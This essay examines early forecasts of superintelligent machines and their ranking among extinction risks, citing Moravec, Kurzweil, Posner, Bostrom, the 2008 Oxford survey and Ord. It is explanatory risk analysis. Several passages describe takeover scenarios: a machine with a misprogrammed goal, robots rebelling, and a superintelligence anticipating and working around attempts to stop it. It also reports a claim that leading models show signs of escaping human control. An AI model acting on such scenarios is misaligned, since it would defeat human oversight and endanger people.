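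Forecasts about computers were much more accurate. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, does roughly 80 trillion calculations a second. That nearly matches Moravec's figure for the brain, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030. It is about a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure, which he expected $1,000 to buy by 2025 at the latest. By Kurzweil's own reckoning, an error of that size delays the forecast date by several years.

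The price of a personal computer mattered less than either man supposed. In 1998 the most powerful supercomputers were already close to Moravec's estimate, but he doubted that anyone would use one for artificial intelligence. In Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million machine to develop one imitation human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available. Companies now spend billions of dollars on training a single model. They can afford to because they train it once and then run as many copies as they like. Moravec noted this advantage in the same chapter, writing that each customer's copy of a trained program is "born" fully educated.

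Kurzweil's forecast for software also looks good. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by convincing people in a typed conversation that it was human. Language models were holding fluent conversations by 2023, and they now write software and do advanced mathematics. They learned mostly from human writing, whereas Kurzweil had expected developers to copy the brain.

Moravec expected robots to acquire the skills of lizards, mice and monkeys before they could reason and talk like people. He thought that experience of the physical world would give them a deeper understanding of language. Instead, programs learned to talk and reason first, without any such experience. Most of the machines that people now worry about are therefore not robots, although the word "robot" appears throughout the early literature.

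The lack of capable robots mainly delays the displacement Moravec described, whereas extinction through a misprogrammed goal would require only a clever program. Still, a program that killed everyone would lose the people who keep its power stations running, so this lack offers some protection, but only until machines can do that work or design robots that can.

### The date of superintelligence

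In his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil still predicts that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He dated the larger break, the "singularity", to 2045. AI Impacts reconstructs this as the time when the computing power that people produce each year would be a billion times that of all human brains. Kurzweil never explained why he set the threshold at a billion. By his own figures, yearly production would match all human brains in the early 2030s, and that alone might be enough to transform the world.

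Brooks remains doubtful. He wrote in January 2026 that a language model has learned which word is likely to come next, so it produces something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true. He doesn't expect any robot before 2050 to understand its own existence, or that of human beings, as well as a six-year-old understands people.

Language models do make things up, and Brooks gives good examples, including lawyers who filed briefs citing invented cases. But describing how a program works doesn't show the limits of what it can do. Brooks made this point in 2002 about the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought a program could not play good chess by mechanically searching through moves, because people play by insight. Dreyfus lost to such a program in 1967. He then said that no program would beat a nationally ranked player and, after one did, that none would beat the world champion.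 Predicting the next word may also look too mechanical to produce real ability, but the programs that do it already write working software.

Researchers' estimates of when superintelligence will arrive still range from a few years to several decades. The charts of the early 2000s can't narrow that range, because they gave a date for matching the human brain, and today's systems are far above the human level in some respects and below it in others. Researchers now disagree mainly about whether programs that help with artificial intelligence research will speed it up enough to cause Good's intelligence explosion, and about how much of that research has to wait for slow experiments, new chips and new power stations.

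## Is the scenario only science fiction?

Some of Posner's reviewers resisted the idea of superintelligent robots because it sounded like a film. Rosen wrote in *Slate* in November 2004 that "a peculiar unreality suffuses his book" and that Posner was blind to the real threats. Hemel, in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, a review for the student newspaper the *Harvard Crimson*, thought several of the disasters could have come from Hollywood scripts, and named *Armageddon* and *The Matrix*. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in *The New York Review of Books*, referred to "run-amok robots" and doubted that "sci-fi scenarios" help anyone deal with a crisis.

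Posner had invited the association with science fiction. Parson noticed that Posner wrote at length, and with affection, about *The Matrix* and *Oryx and Crake*, the novel that gave him the idea for his book. A reviewer for the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, whose piece Mises Daily republished, also found references to *Armageddon*, *Deep Impact*, *Outbreak* and *Terminator 3*, and reported that *The Matrix* had become Posner's favourite film. The same reviewer pointed out that Posner blamed science fiction for making people dismiss catastrophes, yet let it fuel his own imagination.

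### The serious version of the objection

None of these reviewers set out the argument in full, but a strong version of it begins with the fact that people often judge probabilities by how easily they can think of examples. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) describes a study in which people thought that accidents cause as many deaths as disease, when disease causes about sixteen times as many. Two of the researchers later counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely matched the papers' coverage. Films could have a similar effect, because most people have seen several robot uprisings on screen and can easily call one to mind, although none has ever happened.

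Astronomers can check their fears about asteroids by counting craters, and doctors can check theirs against records of past epidemics. There is no record of superintelligent machines, so people who find the idea plausible can't easily tell whether an argument or a film convinced them. Specialists have the same difficulty. Yudkowsky admits that he once put a 90 per cent chance on somebody developing artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, a statement that later seemed to him "complete gibberish".

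A vivid but unlikely threat can also draw attention and money away from real ones. Rosen cited a poll after the attacks of 11 September 2001 in which people saw a 20 per cent chance that terrorists would hurt them personally within a year. He calculated that this would require an attack on that scale nearly every day. His figure was too low, since hurting a fifth of all Americans in a year would take several such attacks a day. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Yudkowsky cites, complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" while neglecting emergency services that could respond to any disaster. The libertarian reviewer thought Posner was distracting people from the danger of governments, which had killed at least 170 million of their own citizens in the twentieth century.

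The complaint about wasted attention fits terrorism much better than robots. Frightened people changed their behaviour after September 2001, but films about robots don't seem to have had that effect. In Read the Sequences' *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky notes that people who had seen the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. The robot scenario also received little attention in the first place. Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had done more work on the habits of the dung fly than on existential risks, and Posner's policy proposals mostly concerned the four dangers he had studied in detail, which did not include robots.

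The point about familiarity is more serious, because if films can make a robot takeover feel likely, that feeling is not a reason to expect one.

### Whether it matters that a danger resembles a film

Hemel's own examples suggest that resemblance to a film is a poor test of whether a danger is real. *Armageddon* is about an asteroid, and asteroids do hit the Earth. Hemel cited one scientist's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that an asteroid will kill a billion people. The strangelet disaster was unfamiliar to nearly everybody, so this test would not have led Posner to exclude it, but the Harvard physicists Hemel consulted unanimously rejected that scenario.

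Yudkowsky similarly argued that a critic who calls a novel about an asteroid strike extreme or apocalyptic may be right, but is doing literary criticism. Estimating the chance of a real strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record. In the same way, showing that machines won't become dangerous requires an argument about machines.

Experts' sense of what is far-fetched can also mislead them. Yudkowsky recounts that when the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" because the possibility seemed too remote to investigate. A few years later Fermi's team built the first reactor. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the opposite mistake in 1991, when he warned on television that oil-field fires in the Gulf could cause crop failures like those of 1816, the "year without a summer". The wells burned for months, but the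 harvests did not fail. Stone (2005) reports in *Anti-Prognostication* that Posner used Sagan's warning to explain why people stop listening to prophets of doom.

These examples make Joy's change of mind about sentient robots after he met Kurzweil harder to assess. It shows that even a computer designer can ignore a question in his own field because it is labeled "science fiction". But Joy mainly replaced his own impression with an expert's opinion, and experts can be wrong, as Fermi and Sagan were. His story is a good reason to examine the forecasts, but not to believe them.

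### Whether films make people worry too much or too little

Posner warned that science fiction lulls people into complacency because the catastrophes in it often don't come about, according to WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), the introduction to a radio interview with him. Stone, however, reports that Posner also thought novels and films sometimes exaggerate the risks. Both could be true. Someone who has seen *Armageddon* might overestimate how often large asteroids arrive and still not want to pay for a telescope to look for them, because the characters in the film stop the asteroid.

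In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the risk-perception researcher Baruch Fischhoff wrote that Posner thought people could picture these disasters, since films had already shown many of them, but struggled with the probabilities. This was especially so when there was no historical record to count from, and people therefore tended to ignore the risk. Posner told an audience in Washington much the same, according to Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005). He spoke of an "imagination cost" and said that such hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously" until they see the results, as they had with the recent Indian Ocean tsunami.

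Yudkowsky describes people who refuse flood insurance even when the government sells it far below its fair price. One researcher concluded that people who live on flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. If people can't extrapolate from a small flood to a large one, they are unlikely to do better with a danger that has no small version to remember. Human extinction is an extreme case, because nobody would be left to remember it. Bostrom added that our survival so far is little comfort, since only a species that had survived could consider the question.

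But Fischhoff also found a weakness in Posner's argument by asking how anyone can know that people pay too little attention to a risk if nobody knows how large it is. Posner moved past this question quickly. He can fairly say that public indifference to robots is no evidence that they are safe, because people would probably be indifferent either way. But to show that people are neglecting a real danger, he needs an independent reason to think the danger is large, and psychology can't provide one.

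Fischhoff was also uneasy about Posner's use of psychology. Posner often gave equal weight to sources of very different quality, and his conclusions did not always match Fischhoff's reading of the research. The two did agree that the special effects in the later *Matrix* films failed to make up for the plots.

### Good-story bias

Bostrom shared the critics' worry but reached a different conclusion. He wrote in 2002 that if films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we should expect to overestimate how likely the futures that make good stories are and underestimate the dull ones. He called this good-story bias.

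A war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots makes a good story, so we should think it less likely than it feels. Bostrom noted that hardly any films show humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and nothing to replace it, because that "wouldn't be much fun to watch". As a result, sudden extinction seems more far-fetched than it should. Correcting for this bias would make robot wars seem less likely and sudden extinction more likely, and Bostrom thought it might even raise our estimate of the total risk.

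The correction weakens Posner's rebellion the most of the three accounts of dangerous machines, because zoos, slavery and mind control are what a scriptwriter would want. Bostrom's machine with a badly chosen goal is much less cinematic, since it has no grudge against anyone and, if it is competent, there may be no fight. Moravec's scenario, in which robots push people out by bidding up the price of land, has very little drama.

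Still, good-story bias gives less support to these duller disasters than it first appears to. Bostrom introduced it as a supposition, and he described the evidence about how people misjudge risks as ambiguous. Many dull futures also contain no disaster. Research might stall for fifty years, or engineers might fix one tedious fault after another until the machines do as they are told. Few people make films about these futures either, so a person correcting for the bias should raise their probability too. Bostrom's argument doesn't show which dull futures should gain most, so it supports only his claim that the total risk "possibly" goes up.

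The bias can also favour the philosophers' own examples. A machine that turns the Earth into paperclips is a good story, which must be partly why people keep repeating it. Anyone who believes it because they have heard it often is making the same mistake as someone who believes robots will attack people because they have seen *The Terminator*.

### How stories get into forecasts

Yudkowsky thought that fiction could influence people even when they knew it was fiction. He relied on research into anchoring, the tendency to start from the first number or idea encountered and adjust too little. In the classic experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65, though they had every reason to think the wheel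 was random. In other experiments, people usually denied that an irrelevant number had influenced them when it had.

Yudkowsky reasoned that if a random number from a wheel can sway people's estimates, a whole film should sway them more. He thought journalists who mention *The Terminator* treat it as a historical case, something that happened once and might happen again, rather than as a prophecy. He called this "generalization from fictional evidence".

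Yudkowsky cites no experiment that tests whether films change people's forecasts about artificial intelligence, so he is extrapolating from the wheel to films. His anecdotes do suggest that the problem is common. In the Read the Sequences essay, he says that when he tries to introduce the subject of advanced artificial intelligence, people mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. He had done something similar himself. When somebody cited a character in one of Vinge's novels as a sign that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky objected indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

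A forecaster has to divide probability among many possible outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one and can't say "I don't know". Yudkowsky made fun of the idea of a story told in probabilities, with a hero who creeps into an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent.

Starting with a film also skips most of the evidence needed to arrive at its scenario. Each bit of evidence, in the technical sense, halves the number of possibilities left, and Yudkowsky supposed that it might take 100 bits to single out a scenario as specific as *The Matrix*. Someone who opens by asking whether machines will put us in capsules has skipped the first 98 bits and is arguing about the last two. A film about a war also leads people to ask who will win instead of what kinds of mind it is possible to build.

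Yudkowsky therefore agreed with much of the criticism from Posner's reviewers. By his standards, Posner was wrong to use *The Matrix* to illustrate what robots might do. But he held that people should ignore fictional evidence in both directions, so a film about robots taking over gives us no reason to expect a takeover or rule it out.

He also suspected that the association with fiction makes people careless about extinction. People who would never hurt a child, he wrote, hear about the end of the human race and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. They seem to be thinking about the ending of a novel rather than the deaths of their own families. He offered this only as a personal observation, because nobody had yet tested it experimentally.

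### What each added detail costs

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to be true, even though a detailed story often seems more believable than a vague one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with a description of Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and worried about discrimination. When they asked 88 students to rank statements about her by probability, 89 per cent ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". That ranking can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

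A blogger who heard Yudkowsky describe the fallacy at a conference in New York complained in The New Atlantis (2009) that the example was ridiculous, because "plausible does not mean probable". Another experiment that Yudkowsky cites addresses the possibility that the students were only reporting which description suited Linda better, because its participants chose a bet instead of judging plausibility. Tversky and Kahneman asked 125 students to imagine 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered them $25 if a sequence they had chosen appeared. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. Any series of rolls that contains the longer sequence also contains the shorter one, yet 65 per cent of the students bet on the longer, apparently because it contained more green.

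Professional forecasters also sometimes judge a more detailed scenario to be more likely than a simpler one. At a forecasting congress, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance both that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although its scenario required an extra event.

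The plot of *The Matrix* shows how quickly the details accumulate. The figures in this table are made up for illustration. Each probability assumes that everything in the rows above it has already happened.

| Claim | Chance | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Machines far cleverer than people destroy humanity or take permanent control of it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| They keep people alive | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
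| They do so in order to get energy from them | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| They keep people's minds busy with a simulated world | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4,000 |
| A few people escape and fight back | 1 in 10 | 1 in 40,000 |

On these figures, the last row is 4,000 times less likely than the first, though it may be the easiest to imagine for anyone who has seen the film. Disproving the film's plot would barely change the chance in the first row. If a critic showed that farming people for energy would waste energy, and that the film could therefore never happen, that chance would fall from 10 per cent to about 9.95 per cent.

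Believers in the danger have to apply the rule to their own general argument, because it also depends on a chain of events. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to overestimate the probability of such chains. An argument can sound convincing at every step and still be more likely to fail than not. For example, if seven events must all happen and each independently has a 90 per cent chance, the chance of all seven is only 48 per cent.

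People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. Seven independent dangers with a 10 per cent chance each give a 52 per cent chance of at least one. This strengthens the general argument somewhat, because clever machines could cause extinction in more than one way. Suppose there is an even chance that anyone builds such a machine and that, if somebody does, displacement, rebellion and a misprogrammed goal each have an independent 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Each alone gives an overall risk of 5 per cent, but the risk of at least one is nearly 14 per cent. Adding more routes to disaster cannot raise the total above 50 per cent, because they all depend on the machine existing.

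Reassuring stories have the same weakness as frightening ones. Yudkowsky warned against dismissing a danger based on five separate assumptions when humanity could die out if even one were false. Moravec's story of a comfortable retirement for humanity depended on the taxes, the laws written into the robots' software and the "police" clauses all holding.

### What survives without the films

The science-fiction objection is a good reason to doubt particular plots, such as Posner's scenarios of zoos and mind control, or stories in which a few brave people defeat an army of robots. It is also a good reason for people who believe in the danger mainly because films have made it familiar to be less confident in it.

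The general argument, that machines may come to outthink us and have little use for us, doesn't depend on any of these plots. The passages from Posner that MIRI reproduces don't describe people living in capsules. His argument has gaps, but a critic has to make a case about machines to exploit them. Thorstad's doubts about the intelligence explosion and Brooks's suspicion that the field was missing an idea are objections of this kind, and neither depends on whether films about robots exist.

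Politicians still disagree about whether to take the idea seriously. In September 2026 President Donald Trump dismissed the fear that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity as a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Two months later *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could endanger human survival. Trump's accusation is stronger than Rosen's, because a hoax is a deliberate deception, whereas Rosen thought only that Posner had lost touch with reality. The Chinese essay also claims that leading models already show signs of escaping human control. People can investigate that claim by testing the models, which nobody could do with the robots in Posner's book.

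## How robots ranked among the possible causes of extinction

Several writers of the early 2000s compared the danger of superintelligent machines with that of other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered plagues. Most ranked machines fairly high, but they were often measuring different things, and hardly any of their figures came from data.

### Bostrom's list

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom listed eleven ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly die out, roughly from the most probable to the least:

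1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered disease
6. A nanotechnology accident ("grey goo")
7. Something nobody has foreseen
8. A physics disaster, such as a strangelet
9. A natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet
11. Runaway global warming

He meant the order as a starting point for discussion and attached no probabilities to it. The fourth cause on the list could therefore be nearly as likely as the first, or a hundred times less likely.

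Bostrom ranked nanotechnology first because a self-copying machine the size of a bacterium might destroy the living world, and he thought that designing one would be considerably easier than designing a worldwide defence against it. Building it would take no rare materials or large factories, so for a while anyone malicious who got hold of the technology could use it.

The third item is the risk that we live in a simulation and whoever runs it shuts it down. If future civilisations have enough computing power, they may run so many detailed simulations of their ancestors that most minds like ours are simulated, in which case we probably are too. Bostrom knew this might look frivolous next to nuclear war, but he thought it would be dishonest to leave it out unless somebody refuted the argument. Superintelligence comes fourth, or third for readers who don't accept the argument.

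Bostrom's decision to rank superintelligence above engineered disease is more surprising, because there was better evidence that people could make a deadly disease. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. Nobody had built anything close to a superintelligence. Bostrom didn't explain the order, but he was ranking causes of extinction, which is much harder to bring about than a disaster. A virus might kill billions and still miss people on remote islands, while a machine trying to acquire all the matter in the solar system would eventually reach them.

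The list also leaves out part of the danger from machines, because it covers only sudden extinction. Bostrom separately ranked "shrieks", outcomes in which an advanced civilisation achieves only a sliver of what it could have. The first was a human mind that is copied onto a computer and improves itself until it can overpower everyone else. The second was a flawed superintelligence, and the third was a repressive world government, which a small group might set up by controlling the first superintelligence. If all three count as risks from superhuman minds, such minds might deserve a higher place than fourth overall.

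### Why Posner set robots aside

The publisher's description of Posner's book, as reproduced by Labyrinth Books, lists "conquest by superintelligent robots" among the potential extinction events that deserve serious thought. According to Stone, Posner compared robots to genetically modified salmon, which might escape and outcompete native salmon. He also argued that chess is modelled on war, so robots "several generations from now" might be able to defeat any country. But he studied only asteroids, accelerator accidents, global warming and bioterrorism in detail.

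According to Parson, Posner left robots out because they were still decades of scientific advance away. This fits the forecast of "decades, not centuries" that MIRI quotes, but it is a weak reason for leaving them out. An asteroid 10 kilometres across, large enough to kill most or all of humanity, hits Earth every 50 to 100 million years, so the chance of one in the next 50 years is at most 1 in a million. If robots took the whole 50 years to become dangerous and then had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, they would still be at least a thousand times more likely to do so than the asteroid. Posner also discussed global warming at length, though its worst effects were decades away too.

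A delay before a danger arises matters more if people can use the time to learn about it. Stone reports that Posner set grey goo aside because nanotechnology lay in the distant future and people could respond once they knew more. The same reasoning would apply to robots if they became dangerous slowly. But Posner agreed with Kurzweil that a computer that reached human intelligence would quickly surpass it. If so, people might learn what they most needed to know too late to respond.

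Peter McCluskey, a stock-market speculator who reviewed Posner's book on his blog in January 2005, was disappointed that it said so little about artificial intelligence. He guessed that Posner's expertise in law and economics wasn't much use for a mainly engineering problem that better laws were unlikely to solve. Posner may have felt unqualified to say more, but he wasn't a physicist either, and he still had plenty to say about accelerators, including who should judge whether an experiment is safe, which he could also have asked about robots.

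Posner's method didn't require a probability for each threat. According to Stone, he thought nobody could assign one to catastrophic global warming, and according to Mises Daily, he admitted he had no idea how likely a catastrophic terrorist attack was. But he believed that threats below some cutoff would take up more attention than they were worth, and he excluded comets on that basis because only about 1 per cent as many comets as asteroids come dangerously close. Neither Stone nor Parson mentions any calculation that put robots below the cutoff.

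The book's layout may explain Posner's choice of accelerators over robots better than either reviewer's theory does. He chose one case from each of his four classes, and robots shared a class with accelerators, for which physicists had already published estimates he could use. Robots didn't become more prominent in his later work on the subject. The abstract of his chapter *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner 2008) mentions asteroids and abrupt global warming but no machines, although the chapter appeared in the same volume as Yudkowsky's on artificial intelligence.

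### Rees on machines and loners

Rees took intelligent machines seriously but ranked them behind nearer threats. In *End of the world?* (2003), a review of Rees's book in Issues in Science and Technology, the physicist Robert Park named superintelligent computers among the new hazards that Rees concentrated on, along with engineered germs and out-of-control nanomachines. A news report reposted on the website BrothersJudd lists "rogue machines" among his biggest threats. According to Campbell (2003), however, Rees was more concerned in *Our Final Century* about technology that already existed or would exist within about 20 years. He offered the bleak consolation that if those fears came true, nobody would get far enough to build supercomputers that could take over.

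In *Our Fragile Future*, Vision's interview with him about the book, Rees called information technology "benign" because it improves people's lives without using more raw materials. He was talking about the environment, so this doesn't contradict the book, but it suggests that computers were not his main concern.

Rees was worried about what individuals could do. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, a 2003 article about a world exposed to biological and computer attacks, he wrote that "just one such loner could be one too many". The risk grows with the number of people able to cause such harm. Suppose that anyone able to make a plague has a 1 in a million chance of releasing one in a given year. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance of at least one release is 0.1 per cent a year. If a million people have it, the chance is 63 per cent. Campbell reports that Rees expected thousands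 or even millions of people to acquire this ability soon, and that he bet $1,000 that a terrorist or ecological catastrophe would kill a million people within twenty years.

Artificial intelligence had moved up the ranking by the time *How soon will robots take over the world?* (Rees, 2015) warned of a post-human future. The same article called scientists "rotten forecasters", often worse than science-fiction writers. Another short essay, *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (Rees, 2015), argued that people who disagreed about advanced artificial intelligence were basically disagreeing about how soon it would come. Rees's own lower ranking of machines in 2003 had also depended largely on timing.

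### The Oxford survey of 2008

The only figures from the period that compare machines directly with a range of other dangers come from an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. The organisers asked participants for their best guess at the chance that each kind of disaster would happen before 2100, and would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the medians, meaning the middle answers:

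| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
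| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes together | not asked | not asked | 19% |

Artificial intelligence tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction, ahead of all wars combined, but ranked second from last as a likely cause of a million deaths.

The participants gave artificial intelligence a 5 per cent chance of killing a billion people and the same chance of killing everyone. They apparently thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would probably leave no survivors. Their figures suggest that only about one in a hundred natural pandemics that large would cause extinction, and one in ten nuclear wars. This pattern fits Bostrom's account, in which a machine with the wrong goal would have no reason to stop killing at a billion people.

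This reading is uncertain because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Suppose three people put the chance of a billion deaths at 20, 5 and 2 per cent, and the chance of extinction at 10, 5 and 0.1 per cent. Both medians are 5 per cent, but only the second person is certain that a disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. The first thinks there is an even chance of survivors, and the third thinks survivors are almost certain.

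Sandberg and Bostrom didn't report how many people took the survey, and the participants, who were attending a conference on global catastrophes, were probably more worried about them than most people. Blank answers were left out, although some participants may have left a box blank because they thought the chance was zero. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the results should be taken "with a grain of salt" and named several likely biases. One is that people tend to give an outcome a higher probability when they are told specific ways it could happen.

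The categories also overlap, since wars include nuclear wars and an army might use nanotechnology weapons or an engineered disease. The form did not list asteroids, accelerators or climate change, so the survey can't show how participants would have ranked machines against three of Posner's four cases. Some participants wrote in climate disasters, asteroids or a totalitarian world government as other risks they considered significant.

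The answers are roughly consistent. Without nuclear wars, which would otherwise be counted twice, the extinction figures add up to a little under 17 per cent, close to the 19 per cent for all causes. Artificial intelligence makes up about a quarter of that 19 per cent. The survey is poor evidence of how likely extinction is, but it suggests fairly strongly that by 2008 the people who studied these risks no longer considered machines a minor risk.

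### What the overall odds measured

Other writers gave a single figure for all causes of extinction combined. Leslie wrote that the chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent", in a passage quoted by Aird (2020), who compiled a database of such estimates. That leaves a risk of at least 30 per cent, or about 7 per cent a century if the risk is the same in every century, much less than the conference's 19 per cent. Leslie reached his figure partly through the doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random sample from all the people who will ever live. On that assumption, it would be surprising to find ourselves so near the beginning if humanity were going to last a very long time.

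Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he set no deadline. When he repeated the figure in 2009, he added "in this century", which makes the claim more alarming. The figure includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential, so it should be higher than an estimate of extinction alone.

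Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom presented this as the chance that "we shall survive" the century, next to the figures for extinction. But Rees told Vision that he meant a setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everybody would die.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Chance |
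|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | Extinction | Five centuries | At least 30% |
| Bostrom | Extinction or permanent loss of potential | None given in 2002; this century in 2009 | At least 25% |
| Rees | Setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war | To 2100 | At least 50% |
| Oxford survey | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% |

Rees seems the most pessimistic only because he was estimating the chance of something much more likely than extinction. None of the three authors said how much of his estimate came from machines. Bostrom also suspected that all the estimates might be too high, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

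### How the dangers differ in kind

Some of the risks can be estimated from data, such as counts of asteroids and the craters they have left. A British task force put the chance of an impact that kills 1.5 billion people at 1 in 250,000. Posner treated this as an annual figure, which implies a chance of about 1 in 2,700 by 2100. The survey's figure for a billion deaths from artificial intelligence is more than a hundred times higher, but it is based on respondents' judgment rather than physical evidence.

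Physicists set an upper limit on the danger from accelerators by noting that cosmic rays have struck the Moon throughout its history without turning it into strange matter. By Parson's account, a team at the European laboratory CERN put the limit at 1 in 500 million a year, and a team at Brookhaven put it at 1 in 500,000. These limits differ by a factor of a thousand, so even this method depends heavily on its assumptions. No comparable evidence exists for superintelligence.

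The chance of survivors also varies widely. Posner thought a natural plague was very unlikely to kill everyone, because a germ that kills its hosts too quickly has trouble spreading, and humanity has survived every plague so far. Park dismissed grey goo for a similar reason. He wrote that bacteria are already tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and that they haven't consumed the Earth because they run out of food. His argument is good against a simple replicator that escapes by accident, but weaker against one designed to eat almost anything, and weaker still against a superintelligence, which could change the design whenever it ran short of materials.

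A superintelligence, like Posner's rebellious robots, could also anticipate people's attempts to stop it and work around them. An asteroid can't respond to countermeasures, and a virus can evolve resistance to a drug but can't anticipate a new treatment. Posner compared war to chess to show what a cleverer opponent might do. Stone objected that poker is a better model because each side in a war hides information from the other. Poker programs were still much weaker than the best human players in 2005, but they have since beaten leading professionals, so hidden information doesn't offer people much protection.

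Most of the dangers that worried Rees require somebody who wants to kill a great many people, though asteroids and natural diseases need no one to cause them. A misprogrammed superintelligence is unusual because it requires a large and skilled effort by people who mean well. Far fewer groups could build a superintelligence than could eventually make a virus, so there are fewer places where things can go wrong. But hardly anyone is trying to make a virus that kills everybody, while respectable companies and universities have been trying to build very intelligent machines for decades, so screening out malicious groups would not help much.

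Superintelligence might also prevent some of the other disasters on the list, so Bostrom argued in 2002 that it would be good to have it early. It could advise governments and speed up work on defences against nanotechnology, which would shorten the period in which an attacker had the advantage. Having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Other technologies offer this benefit to a lesser degree. The research that could produce an engineered plague also produces vaccines, and a nuclear bomb might deflect an asteroid. Park recalls that the physicist Edward Teller once proposed keeping a fleet of nuclear missiles in orbit for that purpose, and adds that most people would rather risk the asteroid.

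This benefit complicates any ranking. In the survey's figures, artificial intelligence accounts for about 5 points of the 19 per cent risk of extinction and everything else for about 14. If superintelligence halved the other risks, the total would be about 12 per cent, compared with 14 per cent if nobody ever built it. A technology could therefore be the largest single danger and still reduce the total risk. The result depends on the assumed reduction, though, and a machine built late in the century would have less time to prevent other disasters. Some conference participants advised governments not to fund artificial intelligence, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would have it first.

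### Later rankings

By 2020 artificial intelligence had moved clearly into first place in one widely read ranking. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each major source over the following hundred years. Aird lists the figures:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
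| Other man-made risks, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

Ord's total is close to the conference's 19 per cent, but artificial intelligence makes up well over half of it, against about a quarter in 2008. Nanotechnology, which Bostrom had ranked first and the conference had ranked joint first, is no longer listed separately. Nobody had observed a catastrophe of either kind in the meantime, but opinions about which technology was advancing faster had changed. Because that was enough to change the ranking so much, the ranking is more a forecast about technology than a measurement of danger.

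Ord warned that he meant his numbers only to show the right order of magnitude, and some people think they are wrong even by that standard. James Fodor, in a critical review of the book, put the risk from artificial intelligence at 0.05 per cent, 200 times lower than Ord's estimate, though he considered only one way it could happen and asked readers not to take the number very seriously. Aird records a researcher who put the risk at 50 per cent. In a 2017 survey of experts in the field, the median estimate of the chance that machines as capable as people would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing extinction, was 5 per cent. That matches the Oxford figure, though the people surveyed in 2017 build such systems rather than study disasters. Aird cautions that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

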